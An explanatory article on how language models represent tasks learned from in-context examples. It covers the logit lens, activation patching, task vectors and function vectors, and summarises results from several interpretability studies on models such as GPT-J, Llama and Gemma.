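# Task Identity in the Late Layers of Language Models, and the Words It Promotes

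## What are a hidden state, a task representation and a vocabulary readout?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. It can pick up a task from its input alone. When a user gives it a few worked examples and a new case, the network continues the pattern. By the time it processes the new case, its internal state depends on which task the examples illustrate. Since 2023, researchers have extracted the task-dependent part of that state as a vector (a list of numbers), inserted it into other inputs, and translated it into words from the network's vocabulary. They study task identity, or which task an input calls for, as distinct from the answer to the new case. The late layers, roughly the last third of the network, are of special interest because the internal state there is closest to the words the model will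 output.

Consider a prompt (an input text) with four short film reviews, three of which have labels:

```
Review: Warm, funny and beautifully acted.       Label: positive
Review: Two hours I will never get back.         Label: negative
Review: The best thriller in years.              Label: positive
Review: The plot falls apart in the second act.  Label:
```

A capable model continues with "negative". The task is to classify reviews by sentiment, and "negative" is the answer to one instance of it.

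### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text in its vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one may take several. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Vocabularies range from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to over 250,000 in BLOOM, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023).

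Each token then becomes a vector, called its embedding, which a stack of layers revises step by step. GPT-3, introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 96 layers, and each vector has 12,288 numbers. Nearly all current language models use this architecture, called the transformer, in which each layer has two parts.

One part consists of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, forms a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. At the final colon of the film prompt, a head can therefore bring in information from the word "positive" after the first review. A head at the first review can't bring in information from the fourth, because the fourth comes later.

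The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call the feedforward network). It works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each number in the result, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the output to the vector at that position.

Both parts add to the vector and neither replaces it, a fact on which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built a way of describing the whole architecture. They call the running vector at each position the residual stream. After the last of L layers its value is simply a sum:

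```
h_L = h_0 + (outputs of all attention heads) + (outputs of all MLPs)
```

where h_0 is the embedding. The residual stream does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues compare it to a communication channel: one layer adds something, and a layer much further on can pick it up. What a layer has added stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative. Heads have plenty of room to avoid each other, since a single head works in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, while the stream of a large model can have tens of thousands.

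A hidden state is the value of the residual stream at one position after one layer. Papers also call it an activation, a representation or a residual stream state. At the final colon of the film prompt, GPT-3 would produce 96 hidden states, one for each layer, and would predict the next token from the last one.

That step belongs to the unembedding, a matrix W_U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The model normalises the last hidden state and multiplies it by W_U, which gives one score per token. These scores are the logits. A token gets a high logit when its row of W_U points in much the same direction as the normalised state. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

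```
P(token t) = exp(logit_t) / sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary
```

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 4 for "negative", 2 for "positive" and 1 for "the", their probabilities would be about 84%, 11% and 4%. Adding 10 to all three logits would leave these probabilities unchanged, so a logit has meaning only in comparison with other logits.

The last hidden state is a sum and the unembedding is linear, so one can also multiply a single head's output by W_U to see how much that head raised or lowered each token's logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) call this technique direct logit attribution in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. It measures only the head's direct contribution, not any effect it has through later layers.

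### Learning a task from the prompt

The film prompt is an example of what Brown and colleagues named in-context learning. The model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same, and all adaptation takes place within a forward pass, the single run from tokens to logits. Brown and colleagues distinguished prompts by the number of demonstrations they contain. A few-shot prompt contains several, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments with GPT-3, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt has none, only an instruction in ordinary language. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot.

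Research on task vectors mostly uses "zero-shot" in a harsher sense. The prompt there has no examples and no instruction either:

```
Review: The plot falls apart in the second act.  Label:
```

This line could continue with "drama" or "two stars" as well as "negative". If a model answers "negative" after a researcher inserts a vector into its hidden state, the vector must have supplied something that the missing examples would have supplied. An instruction in the prompt would invalidate this test, because the model could get the task from the instruction instead of the vector.

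A model given examples in a prompt may learn a new task from scratch, or it may recognise a pattern from its training. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to stay neutral between these possibilities. The second is easy to believe for film reviews, since web text is full of reviews with verdicts attached. The examples may then do little more than select the task the user wants from the many the model can already do.

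### Reading a hidden state in words

Hidden states of every layer have the same number of dimensions as the last one, so the unembedding will accept any of them. The logit lens exploits this. It takes a hidden state h from some intermediate layer and computes

```
logits = W_U · Norm(h)
```

where Norm is the normalisation that the model applies before its unembedding. The tokens with the highest logits form a vocabulary readout. Applied after every layer at the final colon of the film prompt, the lens gives a series of token lists, and in many models the later lists draw closer and closer to the actual prediction.

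Belrose and colleagues derive the formula by splitting the model at layer ℓ. The model's real output is

```
W_U · Norm(h_ℓ + everything that the later layers add)
```

and the logit lens sets the later additions to zero. It therefore gives the prediction that the model would make if all remaining layers did nothing. After the last layer there are no remaining layers. The term that the lens drops is already zero, and the readout is the model's own output. It follows that the last layer's readout, taken at the final colon, contains no independent evidence about the task: it lists the likely next tokens, with "negative" at or near the top. Whatever the readouts of earlier layers reveal beyond the answer, the later layers have removed it or outweighed it by the end.

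The normalisation looks like a technicality, but it affects the result in two ways. Many current models use a version known as RMSNorm:

```
Norm(h) = γ ⊙ h / rms(h)
```

Here rms(h) is the root mean square of the numbers in h, γ is a learned vector that rescales each dimension separately, and ⊙ means multiplication number by number. Dividing by rms(h) scales all logits by the same factor, so it changes the tokens' probabilities but not their ranking. Without this division, halving the length of the state in the toy example above would give logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 and lower the probability of "negative" from 84% to 63%, even though the state would point in the same direction. The learned factor γ matters more for reading word lists. It stretches some dimensions and shrinks others, so leaving it out can change which tokens rank highest. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds a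 learned constant vector, and both steps can change the ranking.

Published formulas differ on whether to normalise the hidden state before multiplying it by W_U. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) applies the model's final normalisation first, as above, while the formula in *LLM Microscope* (2025) multiplies the raw hidden state by W_U. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, normalises only vectors that have not already come out of a normalisation layer. Papers sometimes leave out of their formulas steps that their code performs, so the methods may not differ in practice, but two readouts of the same state are comparable only if both went through the same steps. The problem is worse when the input is a vector that a researcher has built by averaging or subtracting hidden states, because no layer of the model produced it and its length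 may be far from that of any real state.

The lens also depends on the transformer normalising the input to each part of a layer but not the residual stream itself, as most current language models do. If a model normalises the stream after each addition, the formula no longer describes what skipping the later layers would do. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies a chess-playing network of this second kind, and it keeps the later layers' normalisations while zeroing the rest of those layers' output.

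Even in suitable models the readout can mislead, because nothing in training requires intermediate hidden states to be decodable by the unembedding. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token rather than a plausible continuation in more than half the layers. They proposed the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction for each layer. Lincroft and colleagues argue more generally that a token ranked first in the middle of the network may disappear later, and that information the model depends on may never appear as a top token.

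### Changing a hidden state

A readout doesn't change the computation, so it can't show whether the model uses what a hidden state contains. To test that, researchers change the state and observe the output. The standard technique, activation patching, takes three runs. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the source run has the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and the target run has "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but researchers replace one hidden state, at a chosen layer and position, with the corresponding state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that one state was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. If it still answers "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere.

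Ferrando and colleagues write the effect of a patch as

```
effect = diff( f(x), f(x | do(h = h̃)) )
```

in which f(x) is the output for the target prompt x, h̃ is the replacement state, and "do" marks an intervention from outside. For diff one can take the change in a token's probability, or in the gap between two logits such as those of "positive" and "negative". The replacement need not come from a single source run. It can be an average over many runs, a vector of zeros, or the state from an input with added noise. Zeros and noise carry a risk, since they may push the model into states that never occur in ordinary use, and then a change in the output says little about ordinary use.

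For tasks, the source run uses the film prompt with its examples, and the target run uses only the fourth review. The experimenter copies the hidden state at the final colon from the source run to the target run. Some methods add a vector to the existing state instead of overwriting it.

### Three meanings of "the model represents the task"

With these tools, the claim that a model represents the task can mean three different things, and each has its own test.

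On the weakest reading, a task representation means that a classifier can identify the task from the hidden state. To test this, researchers collect hidden states from prompts for many tasks (sentiment, translation, antonyms and so on), train a simple classifier on them, and check whether it can predict the task for new states. If it can, states from different tasks differ systematically. As Ferrando and colleagues stress, even a very accurate classifier shows only a correlation, not whether the model uses the information. The classifier may also rely on something trivial, such as one task's prompts containing many country names.

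A task is transferable if inserting a vector from one prompt makes the model perform the task on another prompt that contains no examples. For this causal test, *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) requires accuracy with the inserted vector to be close to accuracy with the full few-shot prompt and higher than zero-shot accuracy. A vector that passes is a task vector. Ilharco and colleagues had earlier coined the term for a direction in the space of a model's weights. Such a vector changes the model for all prompts, while an activation-space task vector changes the hidden state in a single run.

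Lastly, a task can be readable, meaning that a vocabulary readout of the hidden state or vector contains words that describe the task. For the film prompt, those words might be "sentiment", "review" or "opinion". The labels "positive" and "negative" are harder to interpret, because they could refer to the task, the set of allowed answers, or the answer for this particular review.

There is good evidence that a classifier can identify a task from a hidden state that does not transfer the task to another prompt. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested both classification and transfer on the same prompts, using Google's Gemma V3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They trained linear classifiers to tell 14 tasks apart from the hidden state at a given token and layer, and the classifiers worked reliably at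 tokens throughout the prompt. They then patched hidden states from various tokens into prompts without examples. Hidden states from the colon just before an answer transferred the task well. Those from most other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" that opens a question, did not, although a classifier could identify the task from them. The classifiers may have relied partly on the kinds of words each task involves, which would make the two tests differ even more in what they measure. For two counting tasks, even the colon's hidden states transferred poorly, recovering less than half of the few-shot accuracy when taken from prompts with 32 examples.

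Transfer and readability can also occur without each other, and the structure of the residual stream suggests why. Elhage and colleagues observed that the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly interact with a fairly small share of the stream's dimensions. A vector could lie mostly outside those dimensions, and so have little effect on the readout through W_U, yet still strongly affect attention heads and MLPs in later layers. A state could also score highly on the word "sentiment" without any later layer using it.

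The first word lists were mixed in this way. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, patched vectors for 18 simple tasks into several open models and kept around 80–90% of ordinary few-shot accuracy on average, compared with 10–20% for the query alone. They also projected the vectors of LLaMA 13B onto the vocabulary. For the task of naming a country's capital, the top ten tokens included "capital", "cities" and "administrative", none of which had appeared in the prompt. For a grammatical task, the list contained fragments and first names such as "Lorenzo" and "Isabel", and the only token related to grammar was "partici", presumably the start of "participle".

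## How is a task vector extracted?

Researchers build task vectors by copying one hidden state, adding up the outputs of selected attention heads, or subtracting one average hidden state from another. All three methods start from prompts with worked examples, but they differ in how much information other than the task they leave in the vector.

### Copying one hidden state

Hendel and colleagues used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model continues with "Yellow". The hidden state at the last arrow should reflect the task. But attention heads at that position can also take information from "Corn", so the state may already contain the answer. Copying it into another run could then produce "Yellow" even if the state carries no rule about colours.

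To prevent this, they extracted the state with a dummy query, such as "Plum", in place of the real one. With S for the examples, x′ for the dummy query and x for the real query, the recipe is:

```
θ      = state at the final arrow after layer ℓ, for the input "S, x′ →"
answer = output for the input "x →", with the arrow's state after layer ℓ set to θ
```

The second run contains no examples, so the later layers can't attend to them. Later attention heads can still attend to the real query at its own position. At the arrow, θ overwrites whatever the first ℓ layers had computed about the query. θ also contains whatever the model computed about "Plum". Hendel and colleagues tried to keep such query information out of θ by blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but performance was poor.

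A state taken from an early layer may not contain the task yet, while patching at a late layer leaves few layers to look up the query and work out the answer. Hendel and colleagues tried each layer on a separate development set and kept the best. Accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in the LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 60 layers.

Task vectors achieve 80–90% of few-shot accuracy on average, but results vary widely between tasks. In LLaMA 13B, the vector for putting verbs into the past tense gave 100% accuracy, compared with 98% with examples in the prompt and 1% with the query alone. The vector for naming the previous letter of the alphabet gave 34%, compared with 50% with examples. Pythia 2.8B, a smaller model, reached only 26% on English-to-Spanish translation with the vector, compared with 76% with examples. Some tasks hardly test the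 vector. LLaMA 30B returned the first item of a list 96% of the time with neither examples nor a vector.

In an ordinary few-shot prompt, the later layers could use the examples directly instead of the state at the arrow. To test which matters more, Hendel and colleagues left the examples of one task in the prompt and inserted the vector of another. The model mostly performed the vector's task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector came from a task about "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form in 95% of cases. For two other pairs of tasks, the output matched the vector's task in 77% and 78% of cases.

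They also extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, each time with different examples and a different dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. One run is therefore enough to extract a usable vector, although the vector still depends somewhat on the prompt.

### Adding up the outputs of selected heads

Averaging over many prompts should reduce that trace. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) began by averaging the hidden state at the last token over many prompts about antonyms. They then gave GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, single words without examples and added the average to its hidden state at layer 12. The model produced the correct antonym in 24.3% of cases.

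To find a more effective vector, they looked for the components that carry the task. They searched only the attention heads, which bring information from the examples to the last token. The procedure has four steps:

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over 100 ten-example prompts for a task, using only prompts that the model answers correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that inputs and outputs no longer match. Run the model on this prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. This rise is the head's indirect effect.
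3. Average the indirect effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all tasks, and rank the heads by the result.
4. For the task of interest, add up the average outputs of the top heads.

In symbols, for head j and task t:

```
ā_j(t) = mean output of head j over correct prompts for task t
IE_j   = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head j's output set to ā_j(t))
         − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)
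AIE_j  = mean of IE_j over shuffled prompts and tasks
v_t    = sum of ā_j(t) over the heads with the highest AIE_j
```

The vector v_t is the function vector. Suppose the film prompt has shuffled labels and the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.50 for the fourth review. If inserting one head's average output raises that probability to 0.58, the head's indirect effect on that prompt is 0.08.

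The ranking averages over tasks (18 for GPT-J), so every task uses the same heads, and only the heads' average outputs differ between tasks. Todd and colleagues used 10 of GPT-J's 448 heads because accuracy levelled off at around that number for most tasks. For Llama 2 70B, they used 100 heads. In GPT-J, the selected heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples.

They then added the vector to the state at the last token, about a third of the way through each model, without overwriting what was there. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals.

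| Model | Layer | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples + vector | No examples | No examples + vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 9 of 28 | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 15 of 44 | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26 of 80 | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The tests used only queries that the model answers correctly with ten examples, so the percentages are shares of few-shot performance. Removing this filter made little difference in GPT-J. The test with shuffled examples is easier because the prompt still shows the format and the possible answers, so the vector only has to supply the rule that connects inputs with answers. Without examples, the vector has to supply all three. On 34 further tasks without examples, accuracy with the vectors was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

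The vectors also worked in prompts unlike those they came from. Across 20 other prompt formats without examples, they raised GPT-J's accuracy from 6.2% to 40.0%. For the unfinished sentence 'The word "x", means', the antonym vector raised the share of completions containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%.

The sum leaves out the MLPs and most of the heads. The function vector also adds the selected heads' outputs all at once, whereas heads in different layers normally add theirs one after another. These losses seem to matter less than the gain from leaving out irrelevant material. In the same comparison on GPT-J, the average of the whole hidden state scored only 9.5% without examples, against 57.5% for the sum of the ten heads.

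A successful transfer shows that these outputs can trigger a task, but not that the model needs them when it has examples to work from. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether it does in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked heads by indirect effect on 26 tasks, then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 others while replacing the top heads' outputs with an average over all tasks. For comparison, they also disabled induction heads, which many researchers had regarded as the main mechanism of in-context learning. These heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it.

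Disabling the function-vector heads did more damage than disabling the induction heads, especially in larger models. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as the top 2% of function-vector heads stayed intact. The two groups overlapped by at most 15%, and did not overlap at all in seven models. They are still related, because many function-vector heads behave as induction heads early in training.

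### Subtracting a baseline

An average over prompts keeps everything that the prompts share, and much of that has nothing to do with the task. All the prompts may end in a colon, for instance. A mean-difference vector removes the part that prompts without examples also contain:

```
d_t = mean of h_ℓ(examples for t, query) − mean of h_ℓ(query alone)
```

Both means are taken over the same queries, at the last token and after the same layer. The method needs only two runs per query and no search for attention heads. Some papers also call the result a function vector, although it comes from the whole hidden state.

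A simplified model shows what the subtraction removes. Suppose that the state of a few-shot prompt is a sum c + q + t + e, where c comes from the format, q from the query, t from the task, and e from the presence of examples of any kind. Suppose that without examples the state is c + q + z, where z reflects what the model would do by default. Then

```
d_t             = (c + q + t + e) − (c + q + z) = t + e − z
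(c + q + z) + d_t = c + q + t + e
```

The format and the average query cancel, so adding d_t to a new query's state recreates its few-shot state. Adding a plain few-shot average would count c twice. Since every layer normalises its input, doubling c leaves a smaller share for the query and the task. This may partly explain why the plain average did poorly in GPT-J.

Real layers aren't linear, so the cancellation is only approximate. Even if they were, the vector would contain two terms besides the task: e, which is the same for every task, and −z, which pushes the model away from its default, such as "drama" for a film review. Subtracting the average few-shot state of other tasks, instead of the zero-shot state, would remove e.

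### Finding the heads without patching

Ranking heads by indirect effect is expensive: GPT-J needs 448 patched runs for every shuffled prompt, one per head. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, a preprint from September, replace this search with a subtraction. For each head they compute

```
r_j = mean output of head j at the final colon of few-shot prompts for task t
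      − expected output of head j at a colon in ordinary text
```

They select the ten heads with the longest r_j and add up these vectors. They reason that a head with its usual output at a colon is probably not responding to the examples, while a head with an unusual output may be. For Gemma-2-2B, they compute the expected output from a "mean field", which combines the head's average attention to each type of token with the average vector it takes from that type. For GPT-J, they average each head's output at 241 colons in web text. The method needs correct examples of the task but no shuffled prompts or patching, and once the expected outputs are computed, it needs only one run per prompt.

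On GPT-J, the method found four to seven of the ten heads that Todd and colleagues had published, which lie between layers 8 and 24. Vectors built from either set of heads did about equally well, scoring 84–86% on antonyms, 76–77% on capitals and 97–100% on past tenses. Vectors built from ten random heads scored at most 1%.

The two methods agreed much less on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Only two or three of the ten heads were the same. The patching method chose heads mainly in layers 12–15, and the deviation method chose them mainly in layers 6–9. For each set of heads, Adler and colleagues tested both the plain sum of average outputs and the sum of deviations r_j as the task vector. The table shows the share of correct answers when the prompt contained no examples.

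| Task | Patching heads, plain sum | Patching heads, deviations | Deviation heads, plain sum | Deviation heads, deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Country to capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Country to language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Country to currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| English to French | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

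Adler and colleagues describe their selection as comparable with patching, and the two complete methods (the first and last columns) do have similar averages, 0.38 and 0.39. But the methods differ on individual tasks. The deviation heads fail completely on capitals and currencies and do far better on past tenses. A researcher would have to test the vector on a new task before trusting either selection.

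The best average, 0.58, comes from combining patching heads with deviations from a baseline. With these heads, subtracting the baseline never lowered accuracy and often raised it considerably, although the baseline was ordinary text rather than a zero-shot prompt. Patching may also have been at a disadvantage because it used only 20 correct and 10 shuffled prompts per task, far fewer than the original study.

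### Do instructions give the same vector as examples?

A user can also describe a task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city". If a model represented a task the same way however the user presented it, examples and instructions should produce the same vector. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the patching method to test this in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*

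An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so the researchers needed other uninformative prompts. They used random token sequences to which the model assigns about the same probability as the instruction, Wikipedia passages of similar length and probability, and instructions for other tasks. A larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, wrote candidate instructions, and the researchers kept the five best for each of about 50 tasks. They built the vector from each model's top 20 attention heads and added it about a third of the way through the layers, after layer 9 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B and layer 11 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

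In the models where they worked best, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%. They came largely from different heads than the vectors extracted from examples. The top 20 heads for each kind of prompt had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Each instruction head also had a smaller effect, which suggests that the effect is spread across more heads.

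Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either one alone. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and in some models and tests this did about as well. Part of the benefit therefore comes from a stronger intervention, so the improvement alone doesn't show that the two vectors contain different information.

They also built mixed vectors, selecting heads on one kind of prompt, instructions or examples, and taking the average outputs from the other. Accuracy usually fell less when they combined instruction heads with outputs from examples than when they did the reverse. The instruction heads thus play some part in learning from examples, more than the example heads do in following instructions.

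A function vector therefore represents a task as one kind of prompt presents it. The model could still have a representation common to both kinds of prompt elsewhere. In the few heads that both kinds share, their average outputs were more alike in later layers, and all these vectors are added to the model at much earlier layers.

### How often do the methods work?

The original studies each covered a handful of models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 word-pair tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation. They tried every layer for task vectors in the style of Hendel and colleagues. For function vectors, they also varied the number of heads from 2 to 1,024 and multiplied the vector by factors from 0.5 to 64. The table shows how many combinations of model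 and task reached a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings found | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are generous because each comes from the best setting for that model and task. With 50 test pairs for function vectors and hundreds of possible settings, some of the best results will be partly due to luck.

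The contrast with the earlier studies is smaller than it looks, since an average can be high while many tasks fall short. In LLaMA 13B, the vectors of Hendel and colleagues retained about 91% of few-shot accuracy on average, but only 10 of the 18 tasks (56%) reached 90%. Da Silva and colleagues found a success rate of 35% across their models, so newer models and other tasks do lower the rate, but it was already well below 100%.

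Task vectors often work poorly for translation from English into another language. In many of the models that Da Silva and colleagues tested, function vectors for translation performed poorly but improved when built from 64 or 128 heads. The weak English-to-Spanish result in Pythia 2.8B and the English-to-French results in Gemma-2-2B fit the same pattern.

Results on Mistral-v0.3 7B conflict with the idea behind function vectors, that a small group of heads carries the task. On country capitals, the vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. A sum over that many heads is not far from an average of the whole hidden state, and the selection no longer identifies where the task is.

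Post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, also affected the methods in opposite ways. Function vectors worked better on average in post-trained models than in the corresponding base models, while task vectors worked worse. In the task-vector tests, all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters gave decent results. Da Silva and colleagues compared numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other architectural features, but none explained which models would fail.

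### What averaging keeps

When averaging does work, the reason is simple. Write the state or head output for prompt i as m + u_i, where m is common to all the prompts and u_i depends on the query and examples in that one. Over N prompts, the average is

```
m + (u_1 + u_2 + ... + u_N) / N
```

If the u_i point in unrelated directions, the length of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so with 100 prompts it is about a tenth the length of a typical u_i. With 100 different countries, the part specific to "Paris" has a weight of one hundredth in the average. The part that makes all the answers capital cities is present every time, so it keeps its full strength.

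In GPT-2 small, a vector for country capitals kept mostly the category, with a small trace of the answers in the example prompts. When Adler and colleagues added the vector, the model named a capital city for all 120 new queries, but only one was correct. They then ranked the vocabulary with the J-lens, a readout that uses a separate matrix for each layer. In the vector from the most readable head, capitals from the example prompts had a median rank of 9, and capitals that did not appear in the task had a median rank of 34. Unrelated words ranked around 21,000th. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding ranks for capitals were 23 and 89 out of about 256,000 tokens, and for past tenses the answers from the prompts ranked no higher than held-out ones.

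Answers average out in this way only if there are many different ones. Sentiment classification has two. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, each label's contribution keeps half its strength, no matter how many prompts are averaged. The contributions are s + d for "positive" and s − d for "negative", where s is what the labels share and d is the contrast between them. In a balanced average, d cancels and s remains. If 60% of the reviews are positive, the average is s + 0.2d, and the vector is biased towards "positive" for every review.

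## What do the late layers hold about the task?

Task vectors from the middle layers transfer best, but the late layers may still hold the task in a form that transfer tests miss. Measurements of single attention heads suggest that this form is the set of allowed answers, such as "positive" and "negative". In six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, the heads most closely connected with that set lie on average about four fifths of the way through the network or later.

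### Transfer peaks in the middle

Most layer profiles come from small collections of word-pair tasks. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2025) measured a profile on a much broader collection. They started from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions with sample answers, and kept the instructions that allow at least 30 different inputs. Two large Qwen models then wrote the input–output pairs. The resulting dataset, QUITEAFEW, has 3,096 tasks, from classifying topics to rewriting sentences as hyperbole.

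For 1,000 of these tasks, they gave Llama-3-8B seven examples and copied the last token's hidden state into a prompt with only a new input, repeating this at each of the 32 layers. Another language model scored the outputs from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness. Average correctness peaked at layer 15 but was still below 3 there. Tasks whose instructions begin with "classify", "convert" or "analyze" improved sharply at that layer, while those beginning with "edit" or "describe" scored about the same at every layer.

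On the full dataset, the vectors from layer 15 scored higher for format than for correctness. The judge had instructions to give any class label a high format score, even if the label was wrong. A model would produce this gap if it had information about the kind of answer to give but not the rule for choosing it. Some tasks went well. Given "World Cup football results" and a vector from a topic-classification task, the model answered "Sports", whereas without the vector it began "A list of the". Other tasks failed completely. When asked to sort "Banana, Pen, Shark" by type, the model with the vector repeated the three words in different orders, but with the examples in the prompt it labelled them as fruit, writing instrument and animal.

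The decline after layer 15 doesn't show that later layers have lost the task, because a vector inserted that late leaves the model few layers to process the new query. A layer profile shows where the task is present early enough for the model to apply it. Other tests are needed to establish what the later layers contain.

### The task at other tokens

The result depends on the token as well as the layer. In the Gemma models, Li and colleagues' classifiers could identify the task both at the colon before an answer, where the state transfers well, and at tokens where it mostly doesn't. To check whether the classifiers had relied on differences in vocabulary between tasks, they repeated the test on nine list tasks with a shared vocabulary, such as choosing the first word of a list or reversing its order. Accuracy remained high, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation.

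They also tested whether the classifiers rely on the same information at both kinds of token. At layer 29 of 62 in the 27-billion-parameter model, they trained a classifier on tokens that mostly don't yield transferable vectors and tested it on the colon that does. It identified every task correctly except some of the list operations, where its accuracy was about 75% (chance was 6%). The signal that identifies the task is therefore much the same at both kinds of token, and the colon's state must contain something more that makes its vector transferable.

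Li and colleagues measured how much of the direction used by the classifier lay within the 20 directions along which the transferable states vary most. The share was 40–60% for the simpler tasks but only 10–25% for list operations. A direction that separates tasks is therefore not necessarily the one that makes the model perform them. This applies to late layers too, although the measurement comes from the middle layers.

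When an answer has several parts, even the state at the colon is incomplete. For example, when a prompt asks for an antonym and then a company, so that "opponent, iDisk" should give "ally, Apple", a vector from the colon produces only the first part. Li and colleagues tried to restore the later parts by patching the comma before each one. The models gave the right next part in 20–46% of cases when the patched states came from the matching commas of a few-shot prompt, but in less than 1% when the state came from the colon.

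Tikhonov and colleagues found the same pattern when Llama-3-8B turned descriptions of cars into JSON, a structured text format with named fields. Each answer contained a colour, a city and a car model. They compared one vector at the arrow before the answer with a separate state for each answer token, copied from the corresponding token in the last example. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 descriptions.

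| Next token | No vector | One vector at the arrow | State from the matching token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field name "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| Field name "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Field name "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The car model | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector had almost no effect. The matching states worked even though they came from a different car. In one example, the state that preceded "green" led the model to write "red" for a red car, so the state carried an instruction to give the colour rather than the colour itself.

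How clearly a model separates tasks also predicts how well it performs them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025) found this relationship in Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In the 2024 version of the paper, they measure separation with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which assigns a hidden state to whichever task is most common among the known states closest to it. The classifier will almost always be right if states from sentiment prompts, for example, form a tight cluster far from states for other tasks, but it will often be wrong if the clusters overlap.

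In a small transformer that Han and colleagues trained on artificial tasks, separation and accuracy rose together during training. The same happened in OLMo-7B, a model with published training checkpoints, on identifying parts of speech. Both could rise because the model was improving generally, so this alone doesn't show that separation improves performance. Han and colleagues found a stronger hint when they fine-tuned selected layers. Fine-tuning the earlier layers could improve both separation and performance more than fine-tuning the later ones. If that holds generally, the late layers mostly work with a task that earlier layers have already identified.

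### How single examples combine

Each example in a prompt provides some evidence about the task, and the model has to combine that evidence. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, call the hidden state at each example's answer a local task vector, and the state just before the model's own answer the global task vector. In the film prompt, the first local vector would be the state at "positive" after the first review, and the global vector the state at the final colon.

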